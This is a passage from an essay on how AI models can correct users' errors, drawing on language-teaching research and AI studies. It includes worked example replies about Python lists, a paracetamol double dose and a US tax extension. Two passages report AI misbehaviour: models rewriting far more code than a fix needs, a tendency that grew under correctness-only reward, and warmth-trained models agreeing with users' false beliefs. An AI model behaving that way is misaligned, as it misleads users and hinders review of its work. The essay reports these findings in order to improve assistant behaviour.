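Models over-correct code as well. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) broke 400 short, working Python functions in one or two small places each, so that they knew the smallest possible fix, and then asked models to repair them. One function needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of them to check or convert the input. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests. When the researchers gave this function to 20 models, those that fixed it every time added from 2 to 60 lines in a typical attempt.

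Across all the models, the unnecessary changes amounted to nearly a fifth of the code on average (0.195 on the researchers' scale). Adding "keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request cut this to 0.131 and made the fixes slightly more likely to work. The researchers also looked at 530 working fixes with especially large rewrites:

- 64% added checks or fallbacks that the fix didn't need.
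- 63% solved the problem again in a new way instead of repairing the existing code.
- 35% changed what the function returned or did.

Training may be one reason assistants rewrite more than they need to. When *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) rewarded a model only for producing correct code, its repairs became more accurate as training went on, but it also rewrote more and more of the original code.

Zhu and colleagues compared only the code, so their results don't show how often a model explained its changes. But a large rewrite makes it hard to find the change that mattered. When three experienced developers compared pairs of working fixes, they nearly always found the one with fewer unnecessary changes easier to review. Beginners would probably have even more trouble with large rewrites.

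A working fix can hide a beginner's error and also reinforce the false belief behind it. Suppose the Python beginner asks why `new_items = items.append("eggs")` doesn't produce a list. The smallest fix is to remove `new_items =`, because `append` has already changed the old list. An assistant might instead return `new_items = items + ["eggs"]`. This works, but it makes a new list, which could strengthen the beginner's false belief that lists can't be changed.

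*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports an experiment on a separate question, whether beginners learn less when an assistant writes the code. The participants were computer science students who were taking or had recently finished their first course. They did three short tasks in C, and the researchers analysed results from 55 students. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could search the web without AI. Then, without seeing their code, they answered ten questions about the tasks, some on general programming ideas and some on details of the solutions. They answered the same questions again two days later.

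| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |

The students with ChatGPT wrote better programs but remembered less about them. They didn't forget significantly faster over the two days, so most of the gap was there from the start, probably because they had taken in less while they worked. An earlier study of Python beginners, which Bergh and Vassar cite, also found that AI improved students' code, but with no significant difference in what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

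The experiment can't separate the effect of unexplained corrections from the effect of having the assistant do the work. Students could paste in the whole task and get a complete program, and no group worked with an assistant that pointed out errors and explained them. The web-search group may have remembered more just because they wrote more of the code themselves.

Kurniawan, Noller and colleagues (2025) worried that tools that generate fixes make students depend on AI, so they built CodeHinter, described in *Designing for Novice Debuggers*. It combines a language model with traditional debugging tools and leaves part of the search for the error to the student. Students in the pilot valued being shown where the error was, but the study did not test what they learned.

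## Choosing whether, when and in which form to correct

Hendrickson's questions range from whether teachers should correct errors to who should do the correcting. Ellis reviewed three decades of answers and concluded that they didn't provide clear advice. The answers differ, for example, on which errors to correct. Burt suggested in 1975 that teachers concentrate on "global" errors, such as wrong word order, which disrupt a whole sentence. Others preferred errors that break a simple rule, or errors that a learner keeps making. But teachers disagree about which errors are serious, and in a 1984 study by Vann, Meyer and Lorenz some of them treated all errors as equally bad. Teachers also have no time to sort errors into types during a lesson.

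An assistant has more time, and it usually knows what the user is trying to do. It can therefore ask about the user's task instead of the type of error. The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary:

1. How sure is the assistant that the user is wrong? If it isn't sure, it should check before it corrects anything.
2. What happens if the error stands? If it could cause real harm, the assistant should correct it explicitly and skip the remaining questions.
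3. Does the error affect the answer? If it doesn't, and little would happen if it stood, the assistant can leave it alone.
4. Does the user want to learn? If not, a repaired text or a one-sentence correction is enough.
5. Can the user repair the error unaided? If so, a hint may be all they need. If not, the assistant should give the right version and a reason.

Nobody has tested these questions together. The evidence on each varies a lot and is thinnest for conversations with AI assistants.

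### How sure is the assistant?

Suppose that users make 1,000 statements of fact, and 100 of them are wrong. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The assistant catches 90 of the errors but also wrongly objects to 27, or 3%, of the 900 correct statements. It judges 963 of the 1,000 statements correctly, yet 27 of its 117 corrections, or 23%, are mistaken, because users make many more true statements than false ones.

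The share depends heavily on who is asking. The table keeps the same assistant and changes only the number of wrong statements.

| Wrong statements per 1,000 | Real errors corrected | True statements "corrected" | Share of corrections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 21 | 7% |
| 100 | 90 | 27 | 23% |
| 20 | 18 | 29 | 62% |

The top row might describe beginners and the bottom row specialists asking about their own field. An assistant can therefore correct novices well and experts badly with the same knowledge. This partly justifies models objecting less often to a professor than to a student.

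Catching more errors would barely reduce the share of corrections that are mistaken. If the assistant caught all 100 errors, 27 of its 127 corrections (21%) would still be mistaken. If it kept catching 90 but objected to only 1% of true statements, the share would fall to 9%.

Figures on how accurately current assistants correct errors are hard to find, but an older system shows that automatic correction can be unreliable. *ChatBack* (Liang, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot for practising English, whose grammar checker was tested on conversations that people had already corrected. Only 56% of the checker's corrections matched the human ones, and it found fewer than a quarter of the errors. Another checker matched more often (63%) but found only half as many errors. The researchers warn that not all the unmatched corrections were wrong, because a sentence often has several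 good corrections and the test recognised only one or two.

A second check can prevent many mistaken corrections. Suppose the assistant re-examines its 117 objections before it replies and confirms 90 of them, 85 rightly and 5 wrongly. Of the 27 it can't confirm, 22 were mistaken and 5 were right. The share of its corrections that are mistaken falls from 23% to 6%, but five more real errors go uncorrected.

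For code, the best check is usually to run it. For facts, the assistant can look up a reliable source. It can also ask itself directly whether the statement is true, since most of the models in *Pushback in a Haystack* objected more often when users asked them directly. This last check is the weakest, because a model that has learned something wrong will probably repeat it.

The result of the check should decide the tone. The assistant should state the 90 confirmed corrections plainly and give the user a way to verify them, such as a line of code to run or the name of an official page. It should not hedge all 117 corrections just because some are wrong, since the people who read hedged replies mostly went on believing the false statement.

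With the other 27, the assistant shouldn't tell users that they are wrong. If the answer doesn't depend on the point, the assistant can leave the point out. If it does, the assistant can say what the point depends on: "Joining dictionaries with `|` needs Python 3.9 or later. Which version do you have?"

Users sometimes object to a correction, and some of them will be right. When a user objects, the assistant should check again rather than give in or repeat itself.

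### What happens if the error stands?

How sure the assistant needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the user is wrong, *H* the harm if the assistant leaves a real error alone, and *C* the harm if it corrects someone who was right. Speaking up does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

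If a wrong correction and a missed error are equally harmful, the assistant should speak up when it is more than 50% sure that the user is wrong. If a wrong correction is four times as bad, as it might be for a nervous beginner who would give up a true belief, the assistant needs to be 80% sure. Its unchecked corrections in the example above, which are right 77% of the time, fall just short. If a missed error is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance of an error is enough, but at such low odds the assistant should mention the danger or ask a question rather than say that the user is wrong.

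Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a rough comparison is often easy. Someone who asks for a packing list for Sydney and calls the city the capital of Australia can get the list without a correction. The same error needs correcting if the person asks how to get from Sydney airport to their country's embassy, because the embassies are in Canberra and they may be about to go to the wrong city.

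Language teachers have a similar test. *L2 error correction criteria and techniques*, an article on classroom correction, advises that when a lesson aims at flowing conversation, an error needs correction only if it interferes with communication. An assistant also has to consider harm that comes later. In the tax extension example, the error does its damage weeks after the user has filled in the form, which is why the question about harm comes before the question about the answer.

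When a message contains several errors, the harm each one does can also help in choosing which to correct. Teaching handbooks generally advise teachers to concentrate on a few types of error, and Ellis cites several experiments in which such focused correction worked. The chatbot for English learners in *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* (Kamelabad, Turano and colleagues, 2026) corrected only one mistake per message, to avoid overloading learners. It always picked the first one in the sentence. An assistant can do better by picking the one that matters most and mentioning the others briefly or not at all.

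### Hints for people who want to learn

Some people who make mistakes don't want a lesson. Ellis advises teachers to find out how their students feel about correction and to agree on its goals with them. He describes a study by Hyland (2000) in which a student on a writing course had her husband correct her work. Her teacher wouldn't accept this and insisted that she try to correct herself. Hyland thought that the teachers she observed controlled feedback too tightly and took too little account of what the students were trying to achieve.

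An assistant can often tell from the request whether the user wants an explanation. A user who writes "I'm learning Python" or "why doesn't this work?" probably does, unlike one who writes "just fix it". If the request is unclear, the assistant can do the task and add the correction in a sentence, which takes an uninterested user a few seconds to read.

If the user does want to learn, the assistant next needs to judge whether they could find the right version themselves. Corder's distinction between slips and gaps in knowledge is hard to apply, as Ellis admits, but consistency is a clue. Someone who writes a word correctly in one line and wrongly in the next has probably slipped, while someone who makes the same error every time probably doesn't know the correct form.

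When there are no more clues about which form of correction to use, a tutor can start with a hint and give more help only if the learner needs it. Aljaafreh and Lantolf (1994) ranked a tutor's help by how explicit it was, from asking learners to find their own errors to showing them examples of the correct pattern. The three learners they followed needed less explicit help over time.

Nassaji and Swain (2000) then compared two Korean learners of English who were working on "a" and "the". The tutor moved through the scale step by step with one learner and gave the other help picked from the scale at random. The first learner needed less help in later sessions and did much better on a final test without help. Two people can't prove much, but the step-by-step method makes sense because it stops at the smallest hint that works.

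Liang and colleagues tried the idea with their chatbot, which ran on a much weaker language model than today's assistants use. Native speakers of Mandarin chatted with it in English about travel, and it checked for five common kinds of grammar error. If someone wrote "are" after "he", the chatbot pointed to the verb and asked what form it should have. After a second failure, it gave the answer. One group got these hints from the chatbot itself, and another got them in a pop-up window. A third group saw a pop-up with the right answer and no hints.

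The researchers analysed ratings from the 120 people who had made at least one of the five errors. People found the hints more frustrating when they came from the chatbot than from the pop-up. Those who got hints in the pop-up felt more confident about their grammar afterwards than those who got the answer straight away. But people who used a wider vocabulary found the hints more annoying than the plain answer, perhaps because they already knew the rule.

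The study had no test, so none of this measures learning. It also left out the weakest speakers, since everyone had to keep up a conversation for at least 12 turns. Its most encouraging result for novices, that committed learners with a narrow vocabulary preferred hints, comes from very few people.

Soyoof, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *From teachers to chatbots*, tested learning by randomly assigning 40 lower-intermediate learners of English in Iran to a teacher or ChatGPT. Over four sessions, both groups got hints about English articles that became gradually more direct. The teacher's group did significantly better, both immediately afterwards and on a delayed posttest. In interviews, the learners seemed to trust the teacher more, because the teacher gave them personal and emotional support as well as technical help.

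This result bears on Hendrickson's question of who should correct. It doesn't show whether hints work better than answers, because both groups got hints. It also may not generalise. Kamelabad and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Kaliisa and others, covering 41 studies, which found no significant difference in learning between feedback from AI and from people. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which students thought feedback useful until they found out it came from AI. Trust may matter more for hints than for answers, because a learner has to believe that a hint will help them reach the answer.

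In *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 70 sessions in which twelve Chinese pupils aged 14 and 15 practised spoken English with a voice chatbot. They sorted everything said by its purpose, then compared the six pupils whose English improved most with the six who improved least.

The chatbot used recasts, prompts and explicit corrections about as often with the pupils who improved most as with the others, but the order of events differed. In one common sequence, the chatbot asked a question, the pupil answered, and the chatbot prompted the pupil to fix an error in the answer. This happened in 28 of the 35 sessions with the pupils who improved most and in 15 of the 35 with the others. The prompts may have helped the first group improve, but it is just as possible that pupils who were already progressing faster gave fuller answers,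 which gave the chatbot more to respond to. He and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

A sensible reading of this research is that an assistant should save hints for people who have said they want to practise and who probably half know the answer, and that two attempts are enough. A user can close the window after the first hint, so the assistant shouldn't rely on a hint alone when the error could do harm.

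### Correct at once, or wait?

Teaching handbooks often tell teachers to save corrections for the end of a speaking activity, to avoid interrupting. Doughty (2001), by contrast, thought that a correction works best in a brief "window of opportunity" while the learner still has the meaning in mind. Ellis, Basturkmen and Loewen (2001) observed teachers who corrected often and immediately without disrupting the conversation. But Ellis found no evidence that immediate correction teaches more than delayed correction.

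Kamelabad and colleagues tested the timing of correction with a chatbot. They enrolled 66 university students, nearly all of them Czech, and 54 finished. The students chatted in English in 12 sessions over four weeks. For 24 of those who finished, the chatbot corrected errors as they made them. The other 30 got a list of their errors and the corrections at the end of each session, and could see it only once. Afterwards, the students tried to fix the mistakes in 25 of their own sentences, about 15 of which contained an error.

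The students with immediate corrections fixed 3.1 errors on average, and those with delayed corrections fixed 2.2, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The students with immediate corrections also rated chatbots higher as a way of learning a language (3.65 against 3.08 out of 7), a difference that was barely statistically significant.

After a month of corrections, the students could fix fewer than one in five of their own errors, which is more striking than the gap between the two groups' scores. The study had no control group and no test at the start, so it can't show whether either timing taught them anything. The researchers suggest that the two groups may have done about equally well because neither had to use the corrected forms. They collected the data in 2022 with GPT-3, and a newer model might correct better.

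For learning, there is little reason to prefer one time for a correction over another, so an assistant can choose the time based on what the user will do next. If they are about to act on a false belief, the correction has to come in the same reply, before any instructions that depend on it. An error that only affects how a message reads can wait until after the answer. Waiting until the end of the conversation is risky, because users don't say when they are about to leave.

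In the voice-chatbot sessions, prompts were associated with progress when they followed pupils' answers, but not when they followed pupils' questions. He and colleagues think that correcting the grammar of a question instead of answering it may disrupt the conversation. Most messages to an assistant are questions or requests, so if someone asks about a visa in broken English, the assistant should give them the visa information and comment on their grammar only if they have asked for that.

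### When a recast is enough

A recast is enough when users already know the correct form or don't need to learn it. If someone asks for a finished text and has mistyped a word, the corrected text is all they want. The same goes for an experienced programmer who leaves out a bracket.

A marked recast also shows where the change is, without explaining it. In one format, Kamelabad and colleagues' chatbot showed the learner's sentence with the correction in green. An assistant can mark a change with bold type or a short note such as "I changed the date in the second paragraph." In code, it can put a comment next to the line it changed.

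Marking a change works when the user would want to know about it and can see the reason for it by comparing the two versions. Someone practising English who writes "I enjoy to watch movies" can learn from "I enjoy **watching** movies." Marking is also right for a CV or a contract, because the user is responsible for every word in it. It is less suitable for teaching a rule, since highlighting didn't make Sachs and Suh's learners significantly more accurate.

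Explicit correction is necessary when the right version alone wouldn't show a novice what was wrong, which is usually the case with a false belief. It is also the only safe choice when missing the correction could hurt someone, even if most people would probably notice a recast.

### A letter, a list and a painkiller

Suppose a user asks an assistant to make a letter to their landlord more polite, and the letter says "I want you to repiar the boiler." The assistant can be certain that "repiar" is a slip. The user has asked for a better letter and not for a spelling lesson, and would have fixed the word on a second reading. A recast is enough, so the reply is just the new sentence:

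> I would be grateful if you could repair the boiler this week.

The decision would change if the case were slightly different. If the user had written "greatful" three times, they probably wouldn't know the right spelling, and a note saying "I also changed 'greatful' to 'grateful'" would save them from repeating the mistake in the next letter. If the landlord's name were spelled "Thomson" in one place and "Thompson" in another, the assistant should ask which is right, because it can't tell.

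The Python beginner thinks that lists can't be changed, which the assistant can disprove by running two lines of code. If the error stands, the beginner may write `backup = items` and think they have a safe copy, when both names refer to the same list. The next `append` will then change the "backup" too. The question also rests on the false belief, and the beginner can't repair it without help. That calls for explicit correction:

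> That's not right about lists. You can change one after you make it, so you don't need to build a new one. `items.append("eggs")` adds eggs to the list you already have. Printing `items` before and after will show the difference. If yours has round brackets, like `("milk", "bread")`, it's a tuple, and you can't change those.

The beginner asked a practical question, and starting with a hint would delay the answer. They also seem to want to learn, and the suggestion to print the list gives them the same experience as a hint, but after the answer. The reply's last sentence allows for the possibility that the beginner has a tuple and is wrong only about its name.

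The third user has two packets of painkillers, one labelled paracetamol and the other acetaminophen. They think these are different drugs and ask whether they can take a full dose of each. Both packets contain the same drug, which Americans call acetaminophen and most of the world calls paracetamol. For most adults a full dose is up to 1 gram and the daily limit is 4 grams. Someone who took full doses from both packets all day could reach 8 grams, which can cause severe liver damage.

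The potential harm is reason enough to correct the user here. The assistant can be almost certain it is right, and if it were wrong, the user would only have gone without a second painkiller.

The gentler forms fail badly in this case. A recast might say "You can take up to 1 gram of paracetamol every four to six hours," which is accurate and leaves the user free to take the acetaminophen as well. A marked recast, such as "paracetamol (acetaminophen)", contains the vital fact, but a reader could take the brackets to mean "or something similar". The hint that seems most natural, "Have you compared the active ingredients?", could even confirm the error, because the packets show two different names. The reply should be explicit, and the correction should come first:

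> No, don't take both. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same drug, so a full dose of each is a double dose, and too much can seriously damage your liver. Choose one and follow the dose on the packet. Check cold and flu medicines too, because many contain it under one name or the other. If you've already taken both, don't take any more, and ask a pharmacist, doctor or poison centre what to do, even if you feel fine.

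The last sentence is there because people sometimes ask whether they can do something when they have already done it.

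## Wording a correction that is plain and not discouraging

Teachers often soften corrections or let errors pass because they are afraid of discouraging students. *Targets and Sources of Oral Corrective Feedback* (Ha and Nguyen, 2021) describes a Spanish study of 55 trainee teachers, 63% of whom would correct only some errors for this reason. An assistant that opens with "That's not right" also risks discouraging the user, and even an accurate correction fails if the user feels stupid and stops asking.

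### Does correction put learners off?

In a 1996 article, the linguist John Truscott argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar in students' writing because research hadn't shown that correction helps, there were theoretical and practical reasons to expect it to fail, and it did harm. He complained that most writers on the subject took the value of correction for granted, and he later made a similar case about speech. Lyster, Lightbown and Spada (1999), in *A Response to Truscott's 'What's Wrong with Oral Grammar Correction'*, conceded that good feedback is difficult to give but thought teachers shouldn't abandon it. The debate was still going when Mohebbi interviewed Truscott for *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*.

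Most experiments since then have found that correction teaches, contrary to Truscott's claim. They provide less evidence about harm, because a method can teach the students who stay while driving away others, who then don't take the delayed posttest.

*EFL Students' Attitudes to Oral Corrective Feedback in Two Different Contexts* (Roothooft, 2025) surveyed 213 university students in Spain and 261 in Algeria about how they felt when a teacher corrected their spoken English on the spot.

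| Answer | Spain | Algeria |
|---|---|---|
| I always want to be corrected | 68% | 57% |
| I often feel grateful | 62% | 48% |
| I sometimes feel embarrassed | 40% | 32% |
| I sometimes freeze up | 38% | 26% |
| I never think I'll speak less English in class from now on | 38% | 58% |

Only 0.5% of students in Spain and 1.9% in Algeria wanted no correction at all. But students felt embarrassed as well as grateful, and correction had at some time made most of the Spanish students feel like speaking less. Most students in both countries said this happened rarely or never, and Roothooft calls the evidence for Truscott's claim of emotional harm limited.

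Other surveys also found that learners want correction. In Sarandi's (2024) *English Preparatory Learners' Beliefs Regarding Grammar Instruction and Corrective Feedback*, about 8% of 191 students in Istanbul disliked being corrected in class, and 80% disagreed that teachers shouldn't correct. *Oral corrective feedback in English as a foreign language classrooms* (Ha, Nguyen and Hung, 2021) found that Vietnamese secondary pupils wanted immediate correction, while their teachers worried about the pupils' feelings. Ha and Nguyen report this difference between learners and teachers across the research, citing Li's (2017) *Teacher and learner beliefs about corrective feedback*, among others. They also repeat Li's warning that survey statements with words like "all" or "only" may have skewed the answers.

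These students were in language classes, where people expect correction, and the surveys measured what they said they wanted, not how they reacted. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe hasn't asked to be corrected. Still, the surveys suggest that people who hold back a correction to spare someone's feelings often misjudge what that person wants.

### Anxious learners

Average results can hide differences between learners. Rassaei (2015), in *Oral corrective feedback, foreign language anxiety and L2 development*, sorted 101 learners of English by how anxious they were about using the language, then gave them recasts, metalinguistic feedback or no correction. The less anxious learners gained from both kinds of correction, but more from metalinguistic feedback. The anxious learners gained significantly more from recasts. Rassaei suggests that recasts interfere less with communication and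 take less mental effort.

This is the best evidence for gentle correction, but other studies contradict it. Sheen (2008) tested recasts on English articles, the same grammar point Rassaei used. *The Effects of Oral Corrective Feedback and Language Anxiety on Pronunciation Development* (Luquin and Roothooft, 2019) summarizes Sheen's finding that recasts helped less anxious learners, but that anxious learners who got them did no better than anxious learners who got no correction. People sometimes cite Sheen alongside Rassaei as evidence that anxious learners need implicit feedback, but Sheen did not test explicit feedback. *Prompts, uptake, modified output, and repair for L2 learners* (Shulby, 2011) examines how prompts affect anxious learners and mentions earlier research suggesting that recasts had a negative effect on them.

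Luquin and Roothooft ran an experiment with 12- and 13-year-olds in Spain and found no significant difference between anxious and calm pupils. They had only five pupils in each group, so they could have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

Anxious learners do not necessarily prefer gentler correction, and recasts can themselves cause worry. Ha and colleagues describe a study of 160 Iranian adults, half of them highly anxious, in which both halves strongly favoured explicit correction and metalinguistic feedback. In *Exploring the factors contributing to high anxiety during recast* (2025), a dissertation based on interviews with six Saudi learners, recasts were among the main sources of stress in online lessons.

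So there isn't a good case for hiding corrections from nervous people. If Rassaei is right about mental effort, an assistant can instead reduce that effort by making one short correction at a time and including the answer.

### Comments on the task and on the person

Psychologists have also studied feedback outside language classes. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 effect sizes from experiments in which some people were told how they were doing and others weren't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but worsened it in more than a third of the comparisons.

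Their explanation is that feedback tends to help when it directs people's attention to the task or to the details of how to do it. It helps less, and can hurt, when it makes people think about themselves, such as how clever they are or what others think of them. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) lists some of the average effects that support this.

| Feature of the feedback | Effect when present | Effect when absent |
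|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Praises the person | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Discourages the person | −0.14 | 0.33 |

Discouraging feedback lowered performance, so the worry about harm has a basis. But feedback with praise also had poor results, perhaps because praise, like discouragement, draws attention to the self. These averages come from different experiments, which may have differed in more than their use of praise. The computers in studies from before 1996 also did little more than mark answers, so nobody could have found them chatty or condescending.

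Mueller and Dweck (1998) praised children who had just solved some problems, either for being clever or for working hard, then gave them harder problems that they mostly failed. Afterwards, the children praised for being clever enjoyed the work less, gave up sooner and did worse on the next set than those praised for working hard.

An assistant's correction should be about the claim, not the user. "An extension doesn't give you more time to pay" is as direct as "You've misunderstood how tax extensions work", but it doesn't comment on the user's competence. Reassurance can also draw attention to the user. "Don't worry, beginners always get this wrong" is kindly meant, but it implies that the user looks like a beginner.

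### Compliments and hedges

Managers and teachers often learn to put criticism between two compliments, a technique called the feedback sandwich. Parkes, Abercrombie and McCarty (2013), in *Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance*, tested it in two studies, with 20 and 350 third-year medical students who received written comments on their patient notes. The students thought the sandwiches would improve their later work, but there was no evidence that they did.

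In Henley and DiGennaro Reed's (2015) *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?*, students did simulated office work and got two positive comments and one corrective comment, with the corrective one first, in the middle or last. Putting it first generally worked best. This was a small laboratory study of routine tasks, so it is only modest support for correcting first, but neither study gives any reason for putting a correction between two positive comments.

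Hedging causes a different problem, because people may take the hedge as tact rather than as a sign of uncertainty. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a doctor telling a patient that they would "possibly" develop either deafness or insomnia. People judged deafness more likely than insomnia, although the word was the same. They also took "possibly" as tact more often for deafness, and those who took it as tact gave a higher probability than those who took it as a statement of the odds.

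A hedge before bad news can mean either "I'm not sure" or "I'm sure, and I'm being nice about it." When an assistant writes "that may not be quite right", the user has to guess which it means. Some will guess that the assistant is being polite, but the experiment on indirect pushback suggests that many won't. Hedging out of tact also makes hedges less useful when the assistant is really unsure. The assistant should hedge only when it has real doubt, and say what the doubt is about. "I'm not sure this applies in Scotland" is much more informative than "this may vary."

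### A gentler tutor and warmer models

*AI Twin* is designed to correct learners without making them feel corrected. The learner first records a voice sample of about 30 seconds. When they make a mistake in English, the system rephrases the sentence and plays it back in a copy of their voice, as if a more fluent version of them had spoken. A second AI character answers the improved sentence, so the conversation carries on.

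Twenty Korean adults tried this and two alternatives. One alternative played the rephrased sentence in a neutral voice, and the other listed errors and better expressions as on-screen text. The participants filled in a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6 after trying each of the three.

| | Text corrections | Neutral voice | Own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement (enjoyment, lack of anxiety) | 4.03 | 4.77 | 4.83 |
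| Cognitive engagement (mental effort, confidence) | 4.69 | 4.66 | 4.79 |
| Behavioural engagement (attention, persistence) | 4.48 | 4.55 | 4.60 |

The only significant differences were in emotional engagement, between text corrections and the two rephrasing versions. Hearing their own voice made no significant difference for learners, though 13 of the 20 named that version the most motivating. One learner said that the text corrections hurt: "It felt like someone next to me was constantly saying, 'No, that's wrong'."

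The study didn't test learning, and the learners disagreed about which corrections taught them best. Nine chose the text corrections and nine chose their own voice. One who heard the rephrased sentences was "a little confused about exactly what was wrong". The learners said they took part more carefully with the text corrections than with their own voice. Of the five with the weakest English, only one preferred the AI twin.

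The comparison isn't quite fair to explicit correction, either. The text version listed many faults at once, in writing, in the middle of a spoken conversation, and one learner complained that the amount of text made it hard to concentrate. The number of corrections and the interruption may have caused the harm. No one in the study received just a single sentence saying what was wrong, which would have been much less to take in.

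Designers can also train the assistant itself to be warmer, but this can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten in a warmer tone but meant to keep the same content. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained in the same way to be colder didn't get worse, so the drop in accuracy probably came from the warmth rather than the extra training.

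Those models are old now, and warmth doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. In simulated conversations run by Pulipaka and colleagues, an instruction to be both warm and accurate preserved most of each. The two conflict when the warmth is directed at the claim. "That letter sounds stressful" is warm towards the person and doesn't misstate any facts, whereas "You make a good point" endorses what they said, which is inaccurate if they were wrong.

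### The parts of a correction

Suppose someone plans to look for a new job on their work laptop and asks how to turn on incognito mode so that their employer can't see which sites they visit. A good reply might be:

> Incognito mode won't hide those sites from your employer, because it only stops the browser from saving your history on the laptop. The company network can still record them. It does hide them from someone who opens the browser after you. You could keep your search private by using your own phone on mobile data.

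A plain correction begins with what is wrong, in words close to the user's own, which helps the user connect the correction to their belief. People can't use a correction if they can't find the error, and a bare "Actually, that's a misconception" leaves them wondering which part of their message it refers to.

The right version and the reason come next, and they have the most evidence behind them. Feedback that included the correct solution worked better in Kluger and DeNisi's data, and learners who got a rule could handle new cases more easily than those who got only an example. Here the reason lets the user work out that clearing the browser history won't help either. The reason should be short, often a single clause, since a novice who wants more can ask.

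The third sentence says what the user had right. Incognito mode does hide something, and saying so shows where the true part of the belief ends. This advice is based on reasoning rather than an experiment: someone who learns only that they were wrong may reject the true part of their belief along with the false part. If nothing the user said was right, the assistant should leave this sentence out. It should come after the correction, because if a reply opens with "You're right that incognito mode hides your browsing", anyone who stops reading there will miss the correction.

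The last part gives the user a next step. Several learners in the *AI Twin* study liked explicit corrections for giving them something clear to act on, and a next step also moves attention from the mistake back to the task.

A correction doesn't need all five parts. If a packing list has the wrong date, "The 14th is a Tuesday, not a Monday" is enough.

### Rewriting a bad reply

A user in the United States writes: "I'm getting a tax extension so I don't have to pay until October. Can you help me with the form?" The payment is in fact still due in April. Here is a poor answer:

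> Great question, and it's smart to plan ahead! Form 4868 is quick to fill in. You'll need your name, address, Social Security number and an estimate of your total tax for the year. You may also want to keep in mind that payment timelines can sometimes work a little differently from filing timelines. Once you've sent the form, you'll have until October. You've got this!

Everything in it is more or less true, and the user will probably pay six months late.

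The praise can be cut first. "Smart to plan ahead" approves of a plan that will cost the user money, and the studies of sandwich feedback give no reason to think that the compliments help. "You'll have until October" also has to be cut. It is true of filing the return, but this reader will take it as confirmation that they can pay in October.

The next change removes the hedge. "Payment timelines can sometimes work a little differently" suggests doubt where there is none, so the sentence becomes "An extension doesn't give you more time to pay." This change has the most direct support, from the experiment that compared explicit refutation with indirect pushback. The new sentence mentions the extension and not the user's misunderstanding, in line with Kluger and DeNisi's theory.

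The sentence then moves to the top. Henley and DiGennaro Reed's results suggest putting it there, but the better reason is that the user is about to fill in a form that asks how much they are paying now, and they need to see the sentence before they write a zero.

What remains is to add the missing parts: the April deadline, the reason it matters, the true half of the user's belief and the next step. The instructions for the form follow, since the user did ask for them:

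> An extension gives you until October to send in your tax return, but your payment is still due in April. You'll owe interest, and usually a penalty, on anything you pay after that, so it's best to estimate what you owe and pay as much as you can by then. It's worth sending the extension form, Form 4868, even if you can't pay everything you owe, because the penalty for filing late is much higher than the one for paying late. The form asks for your name, address and Social Security number, your estimated tax for the year, what you've already paid and what you're paying now. Do you have last year's return? It will help with the estimate.

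The new reply is longer than the old one, but the user can act on nearly everything it adds. It has no friendly remarks, but it is friendly enough because it takes the user's problem seriously and helps with it. Nobody has tested the two versions against each other, and the evidence for the separate changes comes from quite different settings.

### Readers in different countries

Users from different places may react differently to the same blunt correction. In Roothooft's survey, 20% of the Algerian students called explicit correction ("No, not watch, watched") a bad way to correct, compared with 10% of the Spanish students. More of the Algerian students also rated full recasts such as "Oh, you watched a film. Which one?" very good (59%, compared with 39% in Spain). But the two groups agreed about the short comment "You need to use the past tense", which more than 40% of each called very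 good.

Roothooft suggests that the two school systems may explain the difference. Spanish pupils learn English through conversation and other subjects from an early age, while Algerian lessons are more formal and centre on grammar and the teacher. Other comparisons found smaller differences or none. Kartchava (2016) found no difference between learners in Quebec and Russia, though its questionnaire described the kinds of correction only in general terms. In a 2023 study of university students learning Thai, Koreans had a lower opinion of recasts and elicitation than Chinese and Japanese students did, but all three groups preferred explicit correction.

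Students' preferences usually vary more within a country than between countries. Roothooft found only a small difference between countries in how students rated explicit correction, and a third of the students in each country rated it quite good. Preferences also vary with proficiency. In an Iranian study that Roothooft cites, weaker learners wanted more explicit correction, while stronger ones preferred prompts.

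An assistant would therefore be wrong to guess from someone's language that they can't take a direct correction. The one sign that Chinese readers respond differently to indirect pushback is too uncertain to base a rule on. It is safer to adapt only the manner of the correction, such as by using the formal "you" in German or Korean or the polite phrases a Japanese reader expects, provided that a native speaker would still understand that the claim is false. Designers have to check this with native speakers of each language, because a clear but courteous "no" can become "perhaps" when a model translates it.

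Roothooft advises teachers to talk to students about how they want to be corrected, and assistants can do the same. One learner in the *AI Twin* study suggested a switch that shows explicit corrections only when the learner wants them. Such a switch would suit comments on grammar or coding style, but it shouldn't hide errors that could hurt the user. Someone who has turned off comments on their English should still hear that their tax is due in April.

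## Training a model to correct plainly

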